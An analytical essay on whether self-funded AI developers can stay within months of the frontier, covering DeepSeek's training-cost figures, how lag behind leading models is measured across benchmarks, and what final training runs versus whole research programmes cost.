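# The minimum capital needed to stay near the AI frontier, and who can pay it from their own resources

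## The argument that AI's followers need no outside capital

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American models on several tests, and many investors began to doubt that building such models takes vast amounts of capital. Their doubt came largely from a paper on V3, the model underneath R1, in which DeepSeek's researchers had put the cost of training at less than $6 million. American companies were then raising and spending billions. The $6 million figure covers only the computing for the final training run, which produces the released model, and excludes the experiments that came before it.

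On Monday 27 January shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by just under 17%. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) put the loss in market value at $593 billion, the largest one-day loss of any company on Wall Street and more than double the previous record, also Nvidia's. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1% and an index of chipmakers 9.2%. Companies that make no chips but had risen on hopes of AI demand also fell: Vertiv, which builds data-centre equipment, lost 29.9%, and the power company Vistra 28.3%. Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) reported that chip, power and infrastructure companies with a stake in AI together lost more than $1 trillion. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, explained the reasoning to Carew and colleagues: if DeepSeek really had a better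 method, the world might need fewer chips, less new electricity and fewer large data centres. Days earlier President Trump had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, and the trade publication Data Center Dynamics now asked how necessary that money was.

The panic passed quickly, and within weeks Nvidia's shares were down only 1% for the month, as the journalist Garrison Lovely noted in The Obsolete Newsletter. Spending did not shrink either. A year later, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to invest about $475 billion in 2026, which proved low. Chicago Booth (2026), the University of Chicago's business school, later estimated that the hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud data centres) spent about $380 billion in 2025 and were heading for roughly double that in 2026.

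So investors were wrong to infer at first that the world would spend less on AI, but a narrower inference remains plausible. If a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, a rich company, state or individual willing to stay a little behind the best models might not need banks or outside investors, however much the largest companies spend.

### How developers make a model and pay for it

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training program adjusts until the model produces useful outputs. In pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model, and the program changes the weights to reduce the model's errors. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In post-training,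 developers refine the model. They may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning works especially well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Developers also use it to make "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. V3 was essentially a pretrained model, to which R1 added reinforcement learning.

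Developers measure the computing behind a training run in FLOP, where each FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁴, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would take a little over a day. Real runs achieve only a share of the chips' peak speed, which engineers call utilisation. Because chips have a price per hour, a FLOP count can be converted into a cost. A model can become cheaper if the price of each operation falls or if better methods, usually called algorithmic progress, reach the same capability with fewer operations.

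Once training ends, the developer can either keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with its leading models, or publish them. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download and run its weights. DeepSeek published the weights of both V3 and R1, so competitors could use, study and build on them.

A developer can fund all this itself, from its own earnings, its owner's wealth or, where a government backs it, a state budget. Otherwise it needs outside capital, which it gets by selling shares or by borrowing, and borrowing takes more forms than bonds and bank loans. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a common arrangement in which a separate company borrows money to build a data centre. The technology company holds a minority stake and signs a long lease, the rent repays the lenders,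 and most of the debt stays off the technology company's own balance sheet. At Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, Meta owns 20% of the venture and funds under the investment firm Blue Owl own the rest, while the vehicle that finances it has raised about $27 billion in debt, according to Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*.

Young companies have a harder time borrowing because lenders have seen little of how they cope with bad years. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, Google and Broadcom help Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, overcome this problem by agreeing to absorb part of the lenders' losses if payments stop. They do so because both profit when customers install more of Google's AI chips.

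Borrowing matters far more now than it did when DeepSeek published its figure. By Chicago Booth's count, the hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of corporate bonds in 2025, compared with an average of about $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and they passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. BIS economists wrote in *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026) that the investment ahead was too large for companies to keep funding from operating cash flow.

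### The five premises

The argument is about leaders, the developers that make the most capable models in existence (the frontier), and followers, the developers that reach the same level later. The lag is how much later they reach it. Commentators in early 2025 mostly made only one or two parts of this argument, which fit together as follows.

1. A given capability gets cheaper every year.
2. Followers can learn from leaders for less than the leaders paid.
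3. So the budget that holds a short lag is a small part of a leader's budget.
4. Several companies, states and individuals can pay that smaller budget from their own resources.
5. They can turn the money into chips, staff and models.

Conclusion: a capital squeeze, meaning a period in which outside capital becomes scarce or expensive, binds only the largest training runs.

The first premise predates DeepSeek. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown set out its logic in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They describe two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that reaching a fixed level of performance takes less investment over time, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that any developer gets more performance from the same budget. In their illustration, the biggest investor reaches a new capability first,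 and a developer with a moderate budget reaches it one period later, by which time the biggest investor has advanced further. The follower therefore gains access but not the lead, which is enough for the argument.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay written days after the crash, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in a year and a little over $6 million in two.

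Lovely put the second premise in terms of "fast-followers", which match a leader's capabilities with less time and money than the leader needed. They can read published research, start from open weights or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. They also know that the capabilities are achievable and can skip some of the approaches that failed.

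How much the argument relies on each of these premises depends on how far the follower lags behind the leader. With costs falling fourfold a year, a follower one year behind needs a quarter of what the leader spent on the same capability, but a follower six months behind still needs half. If the leader has doubled its spending over that year, the one-year follower needs only an eighth of what the leader spends now. Falling costs alone therefore do not make the budget small for a follower that wants to stay within a few months of the leader, and most of the saving has to come from cheap learning.

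DeepSeek was also the main example of a company that needed no outside capital. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that High-Flyer funded the company itself because outside investors saw no business model. The same history shows why the fifth premise needs to be stated separately. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export to China. A buyer that had the same money but started later would have faced a different market for chips, and would also have had to find researchers as good as DeepSeek's.

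### Who drew the conclusion, and who disputed it

Johnston (2025), an analyst at S&P Global's 451 Research, came close to the argument's third step. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told an audience in India that a team with $10 million had no hope of competing with OpenAI in training foundation models, the large general models that others build on. He seemed to be right, since the start-ups Inflection, Aleph Alpha and Character all tried to compete and had to change course. Johnston concluded that DeepSeek's low training costs made smaller companies look more viable than people had thought, but warned that the published figure left out talent, research and experiments. Patrick Moorhead of the analyst firm Moor Insights & Strategy told Fortune that the American developers had "momentary advantages" without durable protection against competitors (Nusca, 2025, *DeepSeek*).

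The argument that followers can keep up cheaply was only later extended to what would happen if capital became scarce. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) is the clearest example. It argues that if investors lost faith, American companies would face a severe squeeze, while China's mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital would leave its developers better insulated. The paper reasoned partly from the claim that language models had plateaued, which was mistaken, given the models of 2026, but its point about who depends on investors does not rest on that claim.

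Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objected at the time that DeepSeek's cost figure covered only the final round of training, a fraction of the total, as Sun and Mackenzie (2025) report in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*. He saw no new technology that broke with the existing trend in efficiency, and said DeepSeek seemed to have distilled from Western models, but gave no specifics. Analysts at Bank of America also called the figure misleading because it omitted research, experiments and data, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

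Amodei made the fullest case, arguing that V3's low training cost fit the existing trend. V3 came near the performance of American models seven to ten months older, and ordinary progress would by then have made a model of their quality three to four times cheaper to train. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, by a factor of perhaps two in computing, so the trend implied a training cost about eight times lower than theirs. Amodei also argued that R1 arrived at an unusual moment, when reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that small sums still bought large gains, and expected fewer companies to be able to keep up as everyone spent more on it. Amodei valued the chips that DeepSeek reportedly had at about $1 billion, and Patel and colleagues estimated the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

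Others accepted the efficiency gains but denied that they would reduce demand. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total when technology lets them use it more efficiently. In a post quoted in *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* (2025), Altman wrote that computing power mattered more than ever to OpenAI's plans.

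Hassabis, Amodei and Altman ran companies whose plans depended on investors' belief in large budgets, which is a reason to check their figures, but Johnston had no such stake and made the same point about what the $6 million left out. Little of the criticism touches the argument about followers. Amodei's defence depends on the first premise, since DeepSeek can only be "on trend" if costs fall steeply every year. The corrected totals raise the cost of entry from millions of dollars to over a billion, which rules out most companies, but High-Flyer had paid that much without outside investors. Followers can still fund themselves as demand for chips grows, unless it raises chip prices beyond what they can afford.

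### Why the answer matters

Many people reasonably expect money to set the pace of AI. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured AI progress by the "time horizon" of agents, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a person would take, that an agent completes half the time. In their model, the growth rate of this horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing for research and training. Using OpenAI's projections, in which the growth of computing slows towards 2030, they found that agents able to do month-long tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more chips. If it can, the delays would be shorter.

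Outside capital could become scarce by accident, through a crash or a rise in interest rates, or because a government deliberately restricted it, for example by limiting what banks may lend for data centres. The effect would depend on which developers were relying on that capital. If the argument about followers is right, a shortage would hold back the leaders while self-funded developers continued towards the level the leaders have already reached. The frontier would advance more slowly, but the number of developers close to it might not fall, and the balance among them would shift towards states, rich owners and companies with large profits. Scarce capital would therefore give safety research and regulation less extra time than the leaders' accounts suggest. If one of the argument's premises is wrong, a shortage would also hold back developers much further behind the leaders.

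Worldwide issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited in Mills (2026), *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*. Debt was paying for a third of capital spending on AI at the time. According to Schmedders, a professor of finance, companies that supply the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November. Schmedders points out that lenders can retreat even if nobody defaults. Many separate bonds, loans and funds depend on the same few technology companies, so a cut in one company's spending plans could lower the value of several investments at once and make lenders wary of the next project.

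In November 2026 the European Central Bank said that competition from cheaper AI models and worries about financing could both undermine the high valuations of AI companies, as The Brussels Times reported in *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Followers who need no outside capital could therefore help cut off the leaders' supply of it, as DeepSeek briefly threatened to do in January 2025.

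## What it means to be near the frontier

A follower saves money by arriving later than the leaders, so the argument needs a measure of how much later. Suppose a follower releases a model on day *t* and the model scores *s* on some test. Let F(*u*) be the best score that any leader's model had reached by day *u*. Then

lag = *t* − (the earliest day *u* on which F(*u*) ≥ *s*).

The argument about followers depends on the lag, but people who call a model "behind" often mean something else. They may mean the gap in points, F(*t*) − *s*, which is the leaders' best score today minus the follower's, or the gap in usefulness, which is how much more a paying customer gets done with the leader's model.

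### Counting the days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026 by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because its scale stays the same over several years. The index is a statistical estimate of general capability across the company's tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. For each major open-weight release, the lag is the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded the open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public.

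| Model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

A finished model falls another day behind every day. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, and Ergo's from 175 to 177. A developer's lag also grows between releases. Moonshot, a Chinese company, planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It published those of K3.1 Pro 100 days later, by which time K3's lag would have reached 195 days. So even a developer that releases often can go from three months behind to six before its next release. The lag also depends on which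 day counts as the release. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it published the weights, and counting from the first day of sales gives a lag of 52 days rather than 64.

These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is roughly a comparison of followers with leaders, although some followers also keep their weights private. Epoch AI made similar comparisons on its own index and found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. Such averages track whichever open-weight model is best at the time. In June 2026 that was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and in July it was Moonshot's Kimi K3. Because the best open-weight model comes from different companies at different times, no single company can count on staying as close to the leaders as the group does.

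### Points and usefulness

The number of days of progress each point on the Progress Index represents varies. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Ergo had 323. Kimi's 31-point gap to the leader corresponds to 93 days of progress, but Ergo's 14-point gap to Kimi corresponds to another 84 days.

Gaps in points can also change abruptly. The columnist 佘 (2026) reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Artificial Analysis expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on its second scale, the Intelligence Index. Six weeks later the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In the meantime, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index,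 which Raschka describes as nine tests in four equally weighted categories. The new version probably explains why Kimi's own score fell to about 46 from the 55 that Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) had reported in October.

When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of agents' time horizon. If that still held in early 2026, the average gap of 8 points meant that the best open-weight models could handle tasks about a third as long as the leaders' models could.

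Customers consider more than how far a model is behind the frontier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, although it was only about four months behind. They think that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that some AI researchers kept using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple. A follower that funds itself from its own resources can ignore what customers want for longer than one that depends on sales.

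### Why estimates of the lag disagree

When Moonshot released Kimi K3, estimates of its lag ranged from nothing to half a year. The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the lag at a couple of weeks, and the article cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought China had caught up. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six, and suspected it did better on benchmarks than in practice.

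Part of this dispute comes from how lag is defined, and the rest is about which tests to trust. Only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still scored higher than K3 on the Intelligence Index, and both were new. Fable 5 had come out on 9 June, so K3 was about five weeks behind on that index when it launched on 16 July. Raschka's 95-day lag, measured on the Progress Index, goes back to late April.

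Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of tests will do, because each benchmark is designed to separate the models of its day. Developers then improve their models on it until the scores bunch together near the top and no longer separate them. Results in the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), illustrate the problem. GLM-5.2 shows almost no lag on a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, where it scored 98.6%, compared with 97.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

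Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history of language models into three eras, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic, and run a separate set of benchmarks for each. They find a repeating cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. In each new era, open models matched the era's first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era. This helps followers, but the time to catch up differs from the lag, because the leaders have usually released better models by the time anyone matches the era's first. If eras are also getting shorter, the lag could stay the same. The authors acknowledge that their choice of models and benchmarks also rests partly on taste.

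Other researchers deal with ageing benchmarks by joining them into one scale, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does. Their statistical model gives every AI model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of scores. Models that took both old and new tests link the two. CAISI uses a scale of this kind on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

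odds of success = 10^((capability − difficulty) / 400).

Tests that every model passes carry little weight in a single capability score. But such a score works well only if models that lead on one kind of task also lead on others, and open models lag further in cybersecurity than they do in general. Barry's October 2026 estimate for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning, tested on photos of furniture assembly.

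Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 lagged the frontier by different amounts on two kinds of cybersecurity test. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks, but in long simulated attacks on computer networks it only got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the first lag is below that range and the second is near the short end of it.

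A developer can also choose to lag in a particular skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights.

### Hard cases

Raschka points out that laboratories may reach a score privately before they release a model that has it. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, two months before Fable 5. In CAISI's tests it completed 57% of the available steps towards working exploits, against 41% for GPT-5.5, the best public model in the comparison, and 21% for GLM-5.2. If Mythos Preview was already at Fable 5's general level, Ergo's lag is about two months longer than Raschka's figure. Followers also delay their releases, so the real lag differs from the public one only by the difference between the two delays. Leaders have more reason to hold back a strong model,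 for safety testing or for their own use, so the public figures are best read as minimum lags.

A follower can also match the leaders on well-known tests but do far worse on long tasks. When Amazon (2026) introduced its Ergo model, it reported scores on DeepSWE, a public software engineering test, of 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 75.2% for Fable 5.2 and 74.2% for Ergo. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%, Ergo 20.5% and Kimi 13.1%. Amazon keeps those tasks out of its training data, and it had no reason to understate Ergo's score.

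Even on this test, Ergo is probably two to seven months behind the leaders, despite a gap of more than 50 points. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored only 7.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 44.9%, so the leaders probably passed Ergo's score between those months. The gap is so large because the leaders improved so much over the summer. For a customer with long tasks, though, a model that fails four times in five is a poor substitute for one that usually succeeds.

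Kimi K3 had the same weakness in cybersecurity. In a joint test by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), K3 reached an average of step 17 in a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 also never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

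Some developers get close to the frontier and then fall further behind. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind. On Epoch AI's index, its V3.2, released in December 2025, scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, released that April, so DeepSeek's lag had grown to at least seven and a half months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The three results use different scales, so it is uncertain exactly how much the gap widened, but the two later ones agree well. Even Google fell back for a time. In October 2026 its Gemini models were the closest they had been to the frontier since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

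### Holding a lag

Staying near the frontier therefore means staying within a given lag over successive releases. A developer stays within six months, for example, if each of its main models, on release, matches a level the leaders' public models reached no more than six months earlier. The comparison has to cover a broad set of tests, including long tasks. On general capability, Moonshot has come within about three months twice in a row, though that is a short record. Amazon has come within just under six months once, and DeepSeek no longer meets the six-month standard.

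Because pretraining is slow, a developer that aims to stay within three months of the frontier, unlike one that aims for a year, must start building its model before it has seen the one it will have to match. It therefore needs researchers who can guess what the leaders will build. It also saves little by waiting. At the rate of falling costs that Amodei guessed, the computing needed to match a capability three months later still costs about 71% of the original amount.

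A follower six months behind has time to study a leader's released model before training its own. But when the frontier moves fast, the follower's customers and researchers work with much weaker tools. The leaders' best scores on Amazon's long tasks rose from under 10% to over 70% in less than seven months of 2026.

A developer willing to be a year behind may not need to train a model at all. The best open-weight models of 2026 were three to eight months behind the public frontier on most of these measures, so anyone with enough chips to run them could stay within a year of it by downloading each new one. This works only as long as some developer keeps paying to train such models and publishing the weights.

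## What a frontier model costs: one training run or a whole programme

Published figures for the cost of frontier AI range from $294,000 to tens of billions of dollars, mainly because they count different things. People often confuse four sums:

- the cost of the final training run, which is the number of hours that chips spent on it multiplied by the rent for a chip-hour;
- yearly spending on research computing, which also pays for experiments, failed runs and the generation of training data;
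- the purchase price of the hardware, which a developer pays once for chips that it then uses for several years;
- the programme cost, which is everything a developer spends to produce its models, including staff.

Computing that answers customers' requests belongs to none of these, although company accounts often combine it with research computing.

### DeepSeek's two small numbers

DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used 2.788 million chip-hours, according to its technical report (2024). The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with the same computing speed but slower links between chips. Renting them at $2 an hour each would have cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek did not pay this rent, because it largely runs its own data centres.

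When R1 made V3 famous, many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the number. Epoch AI checked it against V3's design and found it plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

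6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek reported about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which gives 2.66 million hours, or $5.3 million, for pretraining. Post-training and teaching the model to handle longer texts took about 120,000 more hours. A cluster of 2,048 chips did the pretraining in about 55 days, running at only 23% of its peak speed. Epoch AI thought this utilisation unspectacular for a team that had tuned its system so carefully, and wondered why the run had been so expensive. Utilisation was probably low because V3 sends each token to a few of its many "experts", sections of the network that mostly sit on different chips, and the chips lose time exchanging data.

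Turning V3 into R1 cost much less. DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that it took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Epoch AI had earlier guessed about $1 million, assuming that the model wrote 64 answers to each of 1,024 questions at every step of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had not published either number for R1, and Epoch AI named them as its largest source of error. Including V3, on which R1 was built, the final training cost about $5.9 million.

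R1's figure, like V3's, leaves out staff and earlier research. According to Patel and colleagues, a team spent several months developing one of V3's main methods, which greatly reduces the memory the model uses while it answers. DeepSeek had introduced the method in an earlier model, V2, so V3's $5.6 million excludes the cost of developing it.

### From operations to dollars

Few leading developers publish their chip-hours, so analysts estimate the FLOP of a run and convert it into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, use this formula:

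cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour.

Peak speed is measured in operations per second, and the 3,600 converts it to operations per hour. The H800's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the number format that most developers train in. DeepSeek used a coarser format, which allows more operations per second. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's AI law, SB 53, begins to apply, needs about 80 million chip-hours. That costs about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. A hundred thousand chips would finish the run in a little over a month.

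That result assumes high chip utilisation. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Within those ranges, the cost of the same run varies almost fivefold. The last row of the table uses a utilisation they consider possible for reinforcement learning.

| Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP on H800 chips | $1.50 an hour | $2 an hour | $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
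| 35% utilisation | $120 million | $160 million | $240 million |
| 15% utilisation | $280 million | $370 million | $560 million |
| 5% utilisation | $840 million | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |

Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which runs chips further below their peak speed than training does. Outsiders know little about the actual utilisation, or share of peak speed achieved. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If half of the operations in a 10²⁶ FLOP run went into reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would cost about $360 million instead of $160 million. FLOP counts therefore become a worse guide to cost as developers do more reinforcement learning.

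### What DeepSeek's hardware cost

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated the price of all the servers DeepSeek was thought to have at $1.6 billion, which is a different measure from DeepSeek's own figures. They added $944 million for operating the servers. That sum probably covers several years, since otherwise running the servers for one year would cost more than half their purchase price.

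The estimate is based on a belief that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. That is about $32,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. DeepSeek never confirmed the count, and it shared the chips with High-Flyer, so they were also used for trading and serving customers. Patel and colleagues were confident only that the company had invested more than $500 million in chips, while Amodei's figure was about $1 billion. The hardware could therefore have cost a third of the estimate, which is still about ninety times the cost of V3's final run.

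These sums are consistent. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 were about 4% of the supposed 50,000, and the run took less than two months. Buying those 2,048 chips at $32,000 each would have cost about $66 million, or twelve times the rent for the run. A developer that wants to train a single model saves most of that money by renting. Buying is cheaper for a developer that keeps its chips busy all year because, leaving aside electricity and upkeep, the rent on a chip at $2 an hour exceeds $32,000 in less than two years.

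Renting also shifts the need for capital to the hardware's owner. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A follower that rents can pay its bills from its own earnings and still depend on a provider that borrowed to buy the chips.

### How much of research computing goes on final runs

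Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research computing. Denain and Wu used these disclosures to estimate how much of that spending went on final training runs. They matched each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, because developers pay for a model months before releasing it. They then estimated the FLOP used to train each model and applied the cost formula. The utilisation, the chip prices and some of the FLOP counts are not public, so they ran the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values. For OpenAI they relied on an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

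| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares have wide error bars. MiniMax's depends heavily on the final run of Hailuo 02, a video-generation model, which cost a median estimate of $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the research that led to them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers fees to outside computing providers but not research on hardware it owns.

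The study also measures spending rather than computing operations (FLOP). Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Even so, three companies of very different sizes, in two countries, all spent most of their research computing on something other than final runs. Multiplying the cost of a developer's final runs by four to ten gives a rough estimate of its spending on research computing. For V3 alone, that is $25 million to $60 million. Renting 50,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost almost $900 million, far more than this estimate would be even with DeepSeek's other models included. Perhaps DeepSeek experimented much more per model than the other companies did. If not, many of the chips must have arrived late or been used for other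 work, or SemiAnalysis counted too many.

### Small runs and a $10 billion quarter

Late in 2026 the gap between the cost of a final training run and a company's computing bill grew much wider. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that some used considerably less, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic clarified that the count includes post-training, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

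Yet Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). At the $160 million per run worked out above, that would pay for about sixty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic mostly uses chips newer than the H800, and an operation probably costs less on them, so the real number could be higher.

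Serving customers accounts for part of the difference, since every answer Claude gives takes computing. But most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 was for research and development, and by estimate less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

Research on that scale can easily cost more than the final runs, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. Suppose Anthropic trained ten models of 10²⁶ FLOP in the first nine months of 2026, at $160 million each, or $1.6 billion in total. Its computing bill for those months was $18.8 billion. If two thirds of that was for research, the ten runs would account for about 13% of research computing, close to Z.ai's share. The number of models is an assumption, but the example shows that both of Anthropic's figures can be true without anything unusual going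 on.

Developers spent almost nothing on some of this research two years earlier. In one week of July 2026, research done by AI itself used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI agents that design and run experiments use chips for their own reasoning as well as for the experiments.

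Anthropic also paid high prices because about half of the quarter's computing, $5.0 billion, came under short-term commitments. According to the share prospectus quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, such computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under the company's multi-year contracts. The bill therefore grew faster than the amount of computing Anthropic received. A follower that suddenly decided to catch up would also pay these higher prices, since it would have no long-term contracts.

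Timing further widens the gap between the cost of one training run and the cost of a whole programme. Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its computing costs rose 64% in the second quarter of 2026 and 77% in the third, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Anthropic developed the models it released early in the year on a much smaller budget than it had by September, and part of that later budget was for models it had not yet released.

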